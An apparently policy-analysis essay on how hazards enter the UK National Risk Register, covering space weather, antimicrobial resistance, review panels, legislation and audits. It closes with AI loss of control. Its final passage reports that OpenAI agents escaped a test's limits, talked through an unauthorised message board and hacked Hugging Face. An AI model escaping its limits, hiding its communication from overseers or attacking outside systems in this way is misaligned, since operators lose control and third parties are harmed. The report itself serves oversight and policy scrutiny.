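The health department evidently saw this gap. In January 2025 a parliamentarian asked whether ministers had considered adding specific, acute resistance scenarios to the register, such as resistant strains of a fungus that attacks wheat. The health minister, Merron (2025), replied in *Antimicrobials* that the register classed resistance as chronic but that resistance could also "manifest acutely", for example as an outbreak. Her department had therefore commissioned the UK Health Security Agency to write worst-case scenarios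 for bacteria and fungi, based on real-world experience, which the agency would use in its incident plans. Merron did not say whether any of these scenarios would enter the register.

Her answer supports both views of the move. The chronic label did not stop officials from planning for outbreaks, but they had to commission the scenarios separately. Local planners also don't weigh scenarios outside the national assessment against floods and cyber attacks when they decide what to focus on.

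It is harder to tell whether the label has lowered the priority of resistance. The British Society for Antimicrobial Chemotherapy thinks resistance is slipping down the political agenda. Its main example is the closure of the Fleming Fund, which paid for laboratories and surveillance in more than 25 poorer countries. In July 2025 the UK government had listed the fund in the CRA as one of the ways the country was reducing the risk. But the society blames the decline on a preference for emerging diseases such as Covid-19 and Ebola and does not mention the change to the register, so resistance may lose funding to sudden outbreaks however officials classify it.

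Officials could improve on the current arrangement by dividing resistance the way they divide climate change. The CRA covers the climate trend, while the register has separate entries for the heatwaves and floods that the trend makes worse, each with its own scenario and score. The CRA's diagram of linked risks connects resistance to outbreaks of emerging disease and animal disease, but not to an outbreak of a known infection that has stopped responding to drugs. Officials could base a register entry for such an outbreak on the Health Security Agency's scenarios.

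People who propose a hazard that has both a gradual and a sudden form could separate the two themselves. Along with the evidence for the trend, they could describe one event, with a place, a duration and a number of people affected. Officials who receive only the trend have no event to score, even if they accept all the evidence.

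## Making the case before a disaster: advisers, parliaments and legislation

The ash cloud gave space scientists a chance to make their case, and Sally Davies could point to patients who were already dying of resistant infections. People worried about a hazard with neither a recent disaster nor a rising death toll need another way to get it onto a risk register. Some have tried to change the rules officials use to choose hazards, some have persuaded a legislature to order an assessment, and some have written to ministers to ask for a new entry.

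### Why experts overlook improbable hazards

In autumn 2010, a few months after the ash cloud, Beddington convened a panel of outside experts on disasters that are unlikely but would do great harm. The Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence had commissioned the work, according to the UK Government's *High impact low probability risks* (2012). The panel met three times in nine months, and its advice appeared in the Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* (2012).

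The panel thought that somebody already knows about most such hazards, and that only a few would escape nearly every expert. Specialists understand some hazards well, such as a storm surge that overtops the Thames Barrier, even if few other people have heard of them. They had also identified severe space weather but understood little about it. A government that consults widely should therefore hear about most such hazards in advance, if the experts are willing to speak.

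The panel was concerned about scientists' aversion to *epistemic risk*, the risk of being wrong. By convention, many researchers report an effect only if chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 5% of the time. This limits false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. A later experiment can find an effect that a journal paper missed, but in a risk assessment the same caution can keep a hazard with thin evidence off the list. Experts can also be too sure of what can't happen. Before Japan's 2011 earthquake, they had not thought one that large was possible on that part of the fault.

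One annex suggests that officials who want probabilities for unprecedented events should ask experts who are not very afraid of being wrong. But such experts may just be overconfident, and the same annex warns that some advisers are so anxious to remove doubt that they give firm advice on weak evidence. It also recommends formal methods for collecting and pooling expert judgements, which are safer because officials then depend less on whoever sounds most certain.

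The panel also wanted officials to study near misses. One annex describes an unpublished analysis of an airline's flight data, which showed that aircraft sometimes touch down far along the runway. This is normally harmless, but if the brakes also failed on a wet runway, a jumbo jet landing at Heathrow could overshoot onto the M25 motorway. Heathrow has more than 230,000 landings a year, so analysts have plenty of data on late touchdowns, even though such an accident has never happened.

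The review made 11 recommendations, including more outside scrutiny of the National Risk Assessment, better detection of early warning signs and more work on disasters that occur together. It did not recommend that officials include hazards on weaker evidence.

It is hard to trace what the government changed as a result. Ten years later, witnesses told a House of Lords committee that the assessment still treated risks mostly in isolation. The committee encouraged energy regulators to make companies report near misses, but the government declined because it thought existing incident reporting was enough. When the Blackett panel met, the register covered the next five years, and the panel advised planners to consider the next 20 to 30 years as well. Instead, by 2021 the classified assessment covered only the next two years.

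### The Lords committee and the two-year window

The House of Lords set up its Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning in October 2020, during the pandemic. Its chair was Lord Arbuthnot, who had warned about solar storms when he was an MP. The committee heard from 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions for its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). Its members also read a non-public version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which most advocates have to criticise without knowing its contents, and twice spoke privately with ministers about possible changes to it.

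Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, defended the two-year window. He argued that officials can describe a risk with more nuance over a short period, because its direction is harder to predict further ahead. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, were more concerned about what they called the *velocity* of a risk, or how fast it can go from unlikely to likely.

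The committee sided with the critics, finding that the NSRA was biased against hazards with low likelihood and high impact. It also noted that estimates of likelihood can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, enough to span two or three of the register's current bands.

The committee asked for every risk to be assessed over five years, and for four groups to be assessed over 15 years as well: chronic risks, low-likelihood risks, risks with unpredictable timing, and the most significant risks. It also wanted several scenarios for any hazard that could take different forms, and a second chart plotting impact against the country's vulnerability. This chart would be particularly useful for a novel hazard, because an assessor who has no idea how likely an event is may still be able to judge how badly prepared the country is for it.

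In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the government agreed to measure risks over up to five years where appropriate, but kept two years for malicious risks because it considered longer estimates too uncertain. It agreed to include more than one scenario where this would reduce uncertainty and the variations would need different responses. It would also update risks continuously and assess chronic ones separately. It promised only to consider giving more weight to vulnerability, and did not address the 15-year assessment.

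When the Lords debated the report in January 2023, Lord Clement-Jones, who had sat on the committee, interrupted the minister to ask why the government would not commit to looking beyond five years (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023).

### What a longer window changes

Moving from two years to five makes less difference than the argument might suggest. The table takes three hazards whose yearly chance stays constant, converts those chances in the same way as the solar storm figures, and compares them with a hazard whose yearly chance starts at 0.1% and doubles every year. The scores in brackets use the current likelihood scale.

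| Yearly chance | Two years | Five years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.0% (3) | 4.9% (3) | 14% (4) |
| 1 in 300 | 0.7% (2) | 1.7% (3) | 4.9% (3) |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.1% (1) | 0.25% (2) | 0.7% (2) |
| 0.1%, doubling every year | 0.3% (2) | 3.1% (3) | near certain (5) |

Lengthening the window from two years to five multiplies the chance of a rare hazard with a steady rate by about 2.5, which raises its score by one point at most. The hazard whose chance doubles every year becomes about ten times as likely. Real hazards don't grow this regularly, but the example shows why the Turing Institute's researchers wanted officials to record velocity, and what the country lost when the government ignored the 15-year assessment. As with antimicrobial resistance, officials who rely on a score that is correct for the next five years can start a slow countermeasure too late.

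A 15-year probability for a new technology warrants caution because it depends almost entirely on how fast the risk is assumed to grow. If the yearly chance in the last row stayed at 0.1% instead of doubling, the 15-year figure would be 1.5%. Officials could have met the committee's request without giving a number, by writing an assessment of what might make the risk rise and how they would notice.

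### The engineers' review

In January 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 NSRA. The academy finished that September, before the Lords committee reported, and made 13 recommendations. It later published the general lessons in *Building resilience*.

The academy's engineers studied 17 cases of how organisations prepare for uncertain events, including Shell's practice of asking experts "what if" questions to test its assumptions about the future of energy. They concluded that decisions should depend mainly on how much harm an event would do and how well prepared people are, "with less focus on likelihood". They also advised basing how often each risk is reassessed on how sensitive it is to changes in technology and society. Both principles favour novel hazards, because their likelihood is usually the hardest part to estimate and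 the quickest to go out of date.

The academy reports that officials implemented many of its recommendations in the 2021–22 cycle, and departments now update risks individually. But likelihood is still one of the two axes of the register's chart, and officials still generally list a hazard only if there is evidence that it meets a minimum likelihood.

It is hard to divide the credit between the engineers and the Lords committee, because the Cabinet Office considered both sets of recommendations together with its own review, and the minister thanked both groups in the 2023 debate. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023) emphasises the engineers, since a Sheffield professor, Joan Cordiner, led their work. The academy probably had the easier task, because officials had asked for its help with a document they were about to revise,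 and its proposals were mostly about how to revise it. The Lords committee also wanted a spending target and an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. The government promised to consider the office once other reviews had finished.

The reviews did not settle how long the list should be, and several of the Lords committee's witnesses thought it was already too long. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, complained that the 2020 register, which listed 38 risks, gave little guidance on where money should go. The 2023 edition had 89, according to the *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* from CLTR, a think tank that works on extreme risks. Many of the additions had previously appeared only in the classified assessment, so the longer list mainly reflects greater openness. Officials will probably still ask what any proposed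 new entry adds.

### Advocates who worked on the method

Some of the pressure for these reforms came from researchers concerned mainly with catastrophes worse than any in the register. In 2014 the government's chief scientific adviser included a chapter by two Oxford philosophers in an annual report on innovation and risk. In that chapter, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014) urged policymakers to take account of unlikely events that could cause human extinction. The report carried a disclaimer that its contributors' views were not government policy.

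By the time the Lords committee invited evidence, this group had more specific proposals. Ord's *Written evidence (RSK0033)* included cost estimates for a system of "three lines of defence" against extreme risks. The *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* (2021) sets out the same idea, which comes from finance. In a bank, one team typically manages a risk, a second oversees the first, and auditors check both. Hilton argued in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the NSRA poorly captured risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate and risks that are improbable but severe. The committee largely agreed, and its proposed independent office would have handled some of the oversight and auditing of departments.

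These researchers chose a sensible target, because a better method would help with every neglected hazard. They could therefore find allies among engineers, insurers and emergency planners who were not concerned with the risk of human extinction. The timing was also good, since Covid-19 had just discredited the old assessment. The government had also committed itself, in its 2021 review of foreign and defence policy, to building resilience to "low probability, catastrophic-impact events", according to *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival.

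However, reforming the method does not guarantee that any particular hazard will enter the register. CSER had warned that human-level AI could be catastrophic if its objectives did not match human values. In the 2023 debate, a member of the Lords committee named artificial general intelligence as a long-term risk that the government had failed to assess properly, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript. The minister, who had just mentioned artificial intelligence, replied that this type of risk poses continuous challenges and needs a different response from acute risks such as flooding or terrorism. Officials took the longer view of AI that advocates had asked for, but they did so by calling it a chronic risk, which kept it out of the register.

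### A law that requires an assessment

In the United States, advocates secured the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess threats to human civilisation over the next 30 years. It names pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, and threats from emerging technologies.

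A law of this kind removes the first obstacle a novel hazard faces in Britain, where officials can leave it out of the register for lack of evidence. The American law instead has assessors report that the evidence is weak. Its 30-year horizon also gives them a reason to consider technologies that may not be dangerous yet.

The research organisation RAND did the work and published *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024. Its researchers assessed six hazards, including AI as the example of an emerging technology. They considered how likely each hazard was, how much harm it could do and how the risk might change over the next decade. They could draw on astronomical and geological records for asteroids and supervolcanoes, but they had nothing similar for AI and gave no comparable estimate of frequency. They treated AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes, such as nuclear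 war and pandemics, more likely or more severe, though they also considered the possibility that people would lose control over their own institutions.

This helped people who wanted a government-sponsored assessment that discussed AI alongside hazards officials already accept. But the researchers did not produce a scenario that a British department could score. Although a legislature can order a report by a certain date, it can't easily make officials act on it. The findings are much easier to locate than evidence of what American agencies have done with them.

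### Standing catalogues in Switzerland and the Netherlands

Switzerland keeps a broad catalogue of possible hazards and selects some of them for a more detailed national risk analysis. Its civil protection office analysed 44 hazards in 2020. It describes three levels of severity for each, and for deliberate attacks it judges how plausible they are instead of how often they occur. A hazard can therefore be in the catalogue before anyone has estimated its probability.

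Switzerland's 2020 analysis ranked a long electricity shortage as the country's greatest risk. In the scenario, the country has about 30% less power than it needs for several months in winter. Switzerland had not had such a shortage in recent decades, but analysts could still estimate the consequences because they knew how much electricity the country used and imported and which services would have to cut back.

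In the Netherlands, a standing network of research institutes and government bodies writes the scenarios, so specialists are already involved when a new hazard comes up. By 2015, the Dutch treated severe space weather as a major national risk (Hapgood, *Space weather*, 2015), although the best-known damage to power grids had occurred in Canada and Sweden. In Britain, space scientists had to form an expert group before officials could assess the same hazard.

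Both countries also use versions of a classification by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn, according to the Lords committee. Renn scores a hazard on nine indicators, including how uncertain the estimates are, whether the damage is reversible and how long it takes to appear. The scores place it in one of six classes. One of them, "Pandora's box", is for hazards whose likelihood and impact are both uncertain and whose damage would be widespread and irreversible. The British chart has no equivalent, so assessors have to estimate likelihood and impact anyway and note their low confidence. The Lords committee recommended Renn's classes, which the Blackett review had described ten years earlier. The government promised only to consider them.

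A catalogue helps a hazard get considered but doesn't ensure that anyone plans for it. If the British government published its list of risks under review, the list could also help hazards get considered, since outsiders could see which ones lacked evidence and offer to supply it.

### Four MPs and digital dependence

On 22 April 2026, the Green MP Siân Berry (2026) and three colleagues from other parties wrote to the Cabinet Office minister in charge of the register and to the chairs of two parliamentary committees. They wanted the register to cover the possibility of a foreign government using its legal powers to make technology companies cut off, disrupt or spy on Britain's digital systems.

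The MPs anticipated the two most likely objections from officials. One was that the register already includes cyber attacks, but a foreign legal order calls for different precautions. For instance, an organisation can recover from an ordinary failure by switching to a backup supplier, but this won't help if both suppliers must obey the same foreign government. The other was that the problem is a chronic risk, because the 2025 Chronic Risks Analysis covers dependence on digital services and the dominance of global technology firms. The MPs argued that dependence may grow slowly, but a government could cut off a service suddenly.

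They also had evidence that other countries took the threat seriously. France was moving senior civil servants to open-source software, and the German armed forces had adopted an alternative to Microsoft Office. Britain had already acted against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, over a similar fear.

The government does not appear to have replied publicly. The 2026 register came out less than three months later. The UK government's guide to it mentions several new technology risks: a digital resilience failure, a disruption to data infrastructure, and cyber attacks on data infrastructure and the water supply. It does not mention one in which a foreign state uses its legal powers. Officials cited the worldwide IT outage of July 2024 to explain the digital resilience entry and reported attacks on water companies to explain the water entry, but the MPs had no comparable event to cite.

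Timing may be part of the explanation, because departments had probably finished most of their assessments by April. The proposal also met only part of the test for malicious risks. The MPs cited American and Chinese laws as evidence of capability and British contracts as evidence of vulnerability, but on intent they said only that recent months had made the possible circumstances "very apparent". They gave no scenario to score, such as an order that stops a cloud company from serving five government departments for two weeks. The consequences of such an order would resemble those of the new digital resilience entry, which weakens the case for a separate one. Diplomats might also object to listing an ally's legal powers as a threat in a public document.

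The Open Rights Group's *MPs call for publication of secret documents that outline chronic risks* reports that the group, which campaigns for digital rights, had made a freedom of information request for the government's unpublished analysis. Victoria Collins, one of the MPs calling for publication, proposed amending a cyber security bill to require ministers to publish a strategy on foreign technology within 12 months. Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT* reports that twenty MPs backed the amendment, and quotes a security specialist who thought it confused foreign interference with protection for British companies.

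In July the Commons science committee, whose chair had received the letter, called for an overall plan for technological independence. It pointed to recent American restrictions as a sign that foreign powers could cut off access to key technologies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026). So the MPs' concern was gaining support in Parliament, although their proposed entry had gone unanswered.

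### What each route demands

| Route | What advocates need | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the method | expertise that officials respect, and a review already under way | a longer window for non-malicious risks and more scenarios, but no guaranteed listing |
| Legislation | sponsors, a majority and usually a larger bill to carry the text | an American assessment that had to cover emerging technologies |
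| Standing catalogue | a plausible description, then enough evidence to analyse it | detailed analysis of hazards that had not struck the country |
| Direct request to ministers | a good argument and a few signatures | no known reply to the four MPs |

A parliamentary question takes even less effort than a letter, but it may not draw out a specific objection. When an MP asked in February 2026 about adding AI loss of control to the register, the minister replied that officials keep all its risks under review (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A question or letter can still be useful if it gets a minister to state an objection, which advocates can then answer with evidence.

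The routes that are easiest to start require the most preparation if they are to lead to an entry. A review panel or a statutory assessment has staff to gather evidence, but an MP who writes a letter has to supply the evidence, or find specialists who will, before a busy department has any reason to start work. The four MPs also did not suggest which department should own the risk.

Reviews and laws take years, and advocates can't choose when they happen. The Lords committee took about 14 months to report, and the first register to reflect its work came out about 20 months later. The preparation that helped the space scientists after the ash cloud would be just as useful to someone giving evidence to a committee.

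## Checking what a listing has changed

Advocates may spend years getting a hazard onto a register, so it matters what they gain. The best evidence comes from the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. It published an investigation of antimicrobial resistance policy in February 2025 and an audit of preparations for severe space weather in March 2026, about fifteen years after space weather entered the national assessment.

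### What the government has built for space weather

Forecasting has improved most. In 2014 the Met Office opened a Space Weather Operations Centre, one of a handful in the world that work around the clock. The South African space agency trains its forecasters there. The National Audit Office reports that the centre's budget rose from £3.7 million in 2024–25 to £6.7 million in 2025–26 and should average £11.2 million a year for the rest of the decade. The UK has also committed about £300 million to Vigil, a European satellite that will launch in 2031 at the earliest and should give better estimates of when a coronal mass ejection will arrive.

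Forecasters can estimate an ejection's arrival time 18 to 96 hours ahead, but they can't reliably judge its strength until about half an hour before it arrives. They also depend on nine satellites that belong wholly or partly to American agencies, and five of these are past their planned lifetimes.

In 2021 the government published a preparedness strategy with 12 broad commitments. The strategy did not state how much disruption the country should be able to withstand, what this would cost or how much risk ministers would accept. Officials stopped formally tracking the commitments in August 2023.

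A rough calculation shows why a target would be useful. The Met Office estimated in 2022 that a solar storm on the scale of the one in 1859 would cost the UK about £9 billion. At the official likelihood of 5–25% over five years, the expected loss is £90–450 million a year. The estimate is very uncertain, and preparation could prevent only part of the loss, but officials could use a figure like this to decide whether they are spending too little.

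It is hard to tell how much of this progress the listing caused. National Grid has required new transformers to withstand solar storms since 2003, eight years before the listing. The clearest link between the listing and funding came in the 2025 Spending Review, when the Cabinet Office asked departments for the first time which of their bids would reduce risks in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). It used the answers to advise the Treasury. Space weather was a large part of the case for five packages of bids, including Vigil and the Met Office's services, and all five received funding. An unlisted hazard would not have had this advantage, but space weather had already been listed for 14 years.

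### Changes of owner

The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy published the 2021 strategy. After the government broke up that department in 2023, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero coordinated the work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took over in April 2025, though the transfer became formal only in December. The UK government's *UK Space Strategy* (2026), published in September, lists a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade as one of its two authors, so responsibility for the risk has probably moved again.

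The auditors found that no department was formally the overall lead. The Cabinet Office had made the Met Office responsible for assessing the risk and divided preparation and response among three departments by the sectors a storm affected. Some officials were unsure what their departments had to do.

The energy department had the equivalent of half a full-time official coordinating all this. It struggled to get senior people to attend the steering group, which should meet at least quarterly. The auditors saw no evidence that the group met between December 2024 and November 2025, around the time of the handover. DSIT was probably better placed to manage the risk because it oversaw both the Met Office and civil space policy. It had two full-time specialists by January 2026, but the move had delayed the work by most of a year.

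One part of the risk still had no owner in March 2026, and officials had been looking for a team to take responsibility for it since August 2023. This part covers the damage and errors that particles from the Sun can cause in microelectronics. In November 2025, about 6,000 aircraft were grounded for repairs after a computer malfunction made one of the same type lose altitude. The manufacturer blamed solar radiation, although cosmic rays from outside the solar system can cause the same kind of fault.

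### Missing plans and postponed exercises

In 2023 the energy department asked other departments to summarise their response plans for 14 sectors that a solar storm might affect. Of the six replies it received, only the one for aviation described any planning specifically for space weather, though the electricity sector, which the energy department covered separately, also had some. A request in 2024 for full plans also brought few responses. Departments cited competing priorities, a lack of resources and poor contact with their sectors. Some teams thought the effects were too uncertain to plan for, so limited evidence can delay planning for a hazard after it is listed, as well as keep it off a register.

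Departments can reasonably rely on general emergency plans, but the auditors found no evidence that the departments doing this had checked whether the plans would work in a solar storm. A plan for ordinary storms, for example, may assume several days' warning and a good idea of which regions will be affected. An exercise in July 2024 showed that nobody had arranged to alert the local resilience forums, whose members would do most of the practical work.

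The energy department ran three discussion exercises in 2024 and intended to follow them with simulations involving industry. Officials postponed the simulations in December because too few response plans were ready. By March 2026 the UK had still not held a full simulation with local responders, although Australia and the United States had recently done so.

Space weather is also unlikely to be included in the national exercise programme soon. The Cabinet Office oversees one exercise of the largest kind each year, and the auditors count more than 60 risks in the NSRA. Recent exercises have covered potentially catastrophic events, such as a pandemic and a national power outage. A risk with a lower impact score may therefore never get a large exercise of its own unless its owner organises one.

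### The storm of May 2024

The storm of May 2024 was the strongest since 2003 and reached the top category of the international scale. The Operations Centre consulted the Space Environment Impacts Expert Group, the scientists who had helped write the original scenario, before issuing its highest warning. It also sent a new kind of briefing with more detail on the likely effects. The government concluded that its arrangements had worked well.

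This was a fair test of forecasting and communication, but the effects in Britain were so minor that nobody had to decide whether to restrict air travel or ask companies to switch off equipment. The storm also came two months before the government introduced its framework for coordinating departments during a solar storm. A weaker storm in November 2025, which officials feared would become severe, tested some of that coordination. DSIT and the Met Office worked together effectively, though DSIT found it needed to make decisions more quickly.

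Neither storm was a test of whether people would act before the damage occurred. Under the framework, the department responsible for each sector decides whether to act early, and companies may not want to pay for precautions until something goes wrong. DSIT can ask the Cabinet Office to activate COBR, the government's crisis committee, but the auditors expect the threshold for asking to be met only after the damage has begun or the time for precautions has passed.

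### Antimicrobial resistance: the policy came first

The government published its first five-year strategy on antimicrobial resistance in 2013, so the hazard's listing in 2015 can't have caused it. The National Audit Office traces concerted action back to a three-year strategy in 2000. The listing may have helped officials defend later plans, but the Office's investigation contains no evidence of this.

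The second five-year plan, for 2019–2024, had five numerical targets. The table shows the results that the auditors had in early 2025.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Halve Gram-negative bloodstream infections linked to health care by 2023–24 | down 1.5% |
| Cut a specified set of drug-resistant infections by 10% between 2018 and 2025 | up 13% by 2023 |
| Cut antibiotic use in people by 15% by 2024 | down 6% by 2023 |
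| Cut antibiotic use in farm animals by 25% between 2016 and 2020 | down 22.6% by 2020; reached the target in 2021 |
| Report what share of prescriptions a diagnostic test supported | not achieved |

The plan had 128 other commitments for the health and environment departments. They had completed seven by January 2024 and thought another 46 were highly likely to succeed. None had an explicit deadline, so it was hard to tell which were late.

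The government spent about £567 million directly on resistance over four years. Only 3% of it went to the environment department, which was responsible for the one target that anyone reached, so lack of money doesn't explain the difference between the targets. That department persuaded vets and farmers to make voluntary cuts, and the farming sector set up its own taskforce early on. The auditors warn that further reductions may be harder because the first ones were "quick wins".

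The plan may still have helped, even though infections rose. The health department estimates that there were about 20% fewer Gram-negative infections in 2023–24 than there would have been without the plan and the pandemic. But it can't separate the effects of the two, and infections fell sharply in 2020–21, when people were avoiding each other and washing their hands more.

The current plan, for 2024–2029, aims only to stop infections from rising above their 2019–20 level. The ageing population makes this harder, but so far the government is missing this target too. According to NHS England's *Antimicrobial resistance (AMR)*, the specified resistant infections were 25.7% above that level by March 2026, while antibiotic use was on target at 5% below its 2019 level. The UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026) reports that resistant bloodstream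 infections in England rose more slowly in 2025, by 3.2% compared with 9.3% the year before.

When the Cabinet Office classed resistance as a chronic risk, the health and environment departments worried that it would become less visible and lose priority for funding. They later told the auditors they thought this unlikely. Adjusted for inflation, direct spending was £156 million in 2020–21 and £157 million in 2023–24, so there was no immediate cut. But the 2023–24 figure covers only the first year of the new system, and departments had probably planned much of that spending earlier.

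The bigger gap is in preparing for a sudden outbreak. The auditors knew of no national exercise that had included antimicrobial resistance, though workshops for local resilience forums had tested some scenarios in 2024. The Cabinet Office told them it was already sufficiently reassured about the government's focus on the problem. Health officials were less confident a few months later, telling MPs that there was some resilience to the chronic threat but that an acute one would be "more challenging", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *UK would struggle with emergency response to antimicrobial infection epidemic, MPs warn*.

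### What a listing does directly

An acute risk on the register gets an owner, a scenario and a place in the assessment that local responders use for their own planning. Space weather has all three, but only the scenario is well developed. Ownership is divided, and although the Met Office has trained local responders, they have had no part in national planning. All three take fairly few resources, mainly some experts' time and a few officials.

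A department does not automatically receive extra money when it becomes responsible for a risk, so satellites, stronger equipment and large exercises need separate decisions by people who control budgets. DSIT, for example, worked out what greater telecommunications resilience would cost but could not find a workable way to fund it.

Antimicrobial resistance got money and attention even though it had no score on the register's chart. A Prime Minister commissioned a review of it, and in 2019 the government made Sally Davies its special envoy on the subject. These two cases suggest that whether a hazard gets money and attention depends more on ministers' interest than on how it is listed.

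A less obvious benefit of a listing is that auditors may check on it. The space weather audit is part of a series on risks in the NSRA, and its interviews ran from June to December 2025. The dormant steering group met again that November. DSIT hired its two specialists between November and January, and asked departments for new response plans in February. The end of the handover may explain all of this, but officials who know a critical report is coming have a good reason to hurry. On resistance, a UK government progress report describes the audit and the parliamentary hearing that followed as "high-level accountability".

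### Signs of a working entry

The two audits suggest some signs that an entry is more than nominal:

- One body coordinates the whole risk and has staff to do it.
- The government has stated what it wants to achieve, precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether it has succeeded.
- Affected departments have written plans for their sectors, and someone outside those departments has checked them.
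- Local responders know who would warn them and how the emergency would differ from those they usually deal with.
- Officials have held an exercise with the people who would respond, and have acted on its recommendations.
- Commitments have deadlines, and the government continues to publish its progress.

In March 2026, space weather as a whole clearly met none of these, although the electricity industry and the government had written and rehearsed a joint plan. Antimicrobial resistance does better on targets and reporting. The UK government's *UK 2024 to 2029 antimicrobial resistance national action plan* (2025), the first annual progress report on the current plan, says that 503 specific tasks now have named owners.

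The signs don't include a fall in the harm itself, because severe solar storms are too rare for a few quiet years to prove anything, and drug-resistant infections can rise even if the policy is helping.

Most response plans are not public, so outsiders will often have to ask about them. An MP could ask when the steering group last met, how many departments have submitted plans and which recommendations from the last exercise are still outstanding. These questions are more useful than asking whether the government takes the risk seriously, because the answer to that will probably be yes.

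## Where AI loss of control stands in official assessments, and how soon it could be listed

The public register doesn't appear to have an entry for AI loss of control, so auditors can't yet check one in this way. Since 2023 officials have treated AI as a long-term trend, though one department has also included loss of control in its own risk register. A series of incidents in summer 2026 gave officials a stronger reason to write a national entry. Earlier listings of other hazards give a rough idea of how long that might take.

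### From chronic risk to departmental scenarios

The UK government named AI as a chronic risk in its August 2023 national risk register. That edition scored only acute risks, so AI had no place on the chart and no worst-case scenario. Later that year, the UK hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, which led to what is now the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models. Officials were therefore studying dangerous AI, but mostly outside the system that prepares the country for emergencies.

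The Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025 has a chapter on AI that discusses misuse, bias and jobs. A chronic assessment suits these problems because they can build up over years. It suits loss of control less well, because the event could begin within hours even if the conditions for it develop gradually.

An MP asked whether the next national risk register would cover AI loss of control. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied on 25 February 2026. He made no commitment, but said that the science department (DSIT) had its own internal AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament. He said that it covered the full range of AI risks to the UK, from defence to the economy.

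This sets a precedent for advocates, who no longer have to persuade the government that the subject belongs in a risk register at all. But Jarvis didn't describe the scenarios, so outsiders can't tell how severe they are or whether DSIT estimated their likelihood. A departmental register also affects emergency planning much less than the national assessment, which councils and hospitals use to prepare. Antimicrobial resistance took at least two years to move from the health department's register to the national one.

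A week after Jarvis's answer, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior science minister, said the government was preparing for possible "very rapid progress with transformative impacts on society", according to Parallel Parliament. Narayan also listed autonomous AI capabilities among the subjects the AI Security Institute studies, alongside cyber attacks and chemical and biological risks.

Ownership of the risk has since become less clear. By September, Narayan was Minister for Artificial Intelligence, attended Cabinet, and worked in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office runs the national risk assessment, so the minister responsible for AI now has colleagues who could start work on an entry. But nobody has publicly confirmed who keeps DSIT's AI risk register, and moving a risk between departments can delay work on it by most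 of a year, as happened with space weather.

### The July 2026 register

The UK government published the latest register on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), reports seven new risks but names only five. The government's guide to the register describes seven, but they don't quite match those named in the announcement.

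| New risk | Named in the announcement | Named in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Interference in democracy | yes | yes |
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | yes | yes |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | yes | yes |
| Digital resilience failure | yes | yes |
| Cyber attack on police systems | yes | no |
| Disruption to data infrastructure | no | yes |
| Disruption to the criminal justice system | no | yes |
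| Accidental damage to the gas transmission network | no | yes |

Together the two lists contain eight risks, one more than the official count. The police and criminal justice items may be a single entry described in two ways, which would bring the total to seven. But the guide links the criminal justice entry to "operational and system-wide pressures", which doesn't sound like a cyber attack. Officials might instead have counted the gas item as a revision, because the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) already included the failure of gas supply infrastructure.

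Loss of control is on neither list. It was probably not in the 2025 register either, since Jarvis told the MP that that register referred to AI as a chronic risk. The 2026 edition therefore presumably has no separate entry for loss of control, though it could be a variation within another entry or appear only in the classified assessment (the NSRA).

In July, officials treated AI as something that makes other risks worse. According to the guide, attackers can use AI to automate cyber attacks, which makes the attacks faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. The Cabinet Office's resilience report, published the same day, lists AI among the country's longer-term challenges and mentions jobs, social trust and deepfakes. In these examples, people use AI to do harm or society adjusts badly to it, and none involves an AI system that acts against its operator's wishes.

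A rule in the guide could bring loss of control into the register by another route. Whenever officials update the assessment, the owner of each acute risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, appear in that risk or make it worse. The owner of the water entry, for example, should now ask how AI changes an attack on a water company. But owners start from the risk they are already responsible for, so they might all overlook an incident that has no attacker.

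### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, the same month the register came out, several AI agents from the developer OpenAI escaped the limits of a test. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, using software tools. The agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the government what the incident meant for its AI safety policy and whether the reporting rules were adequate.

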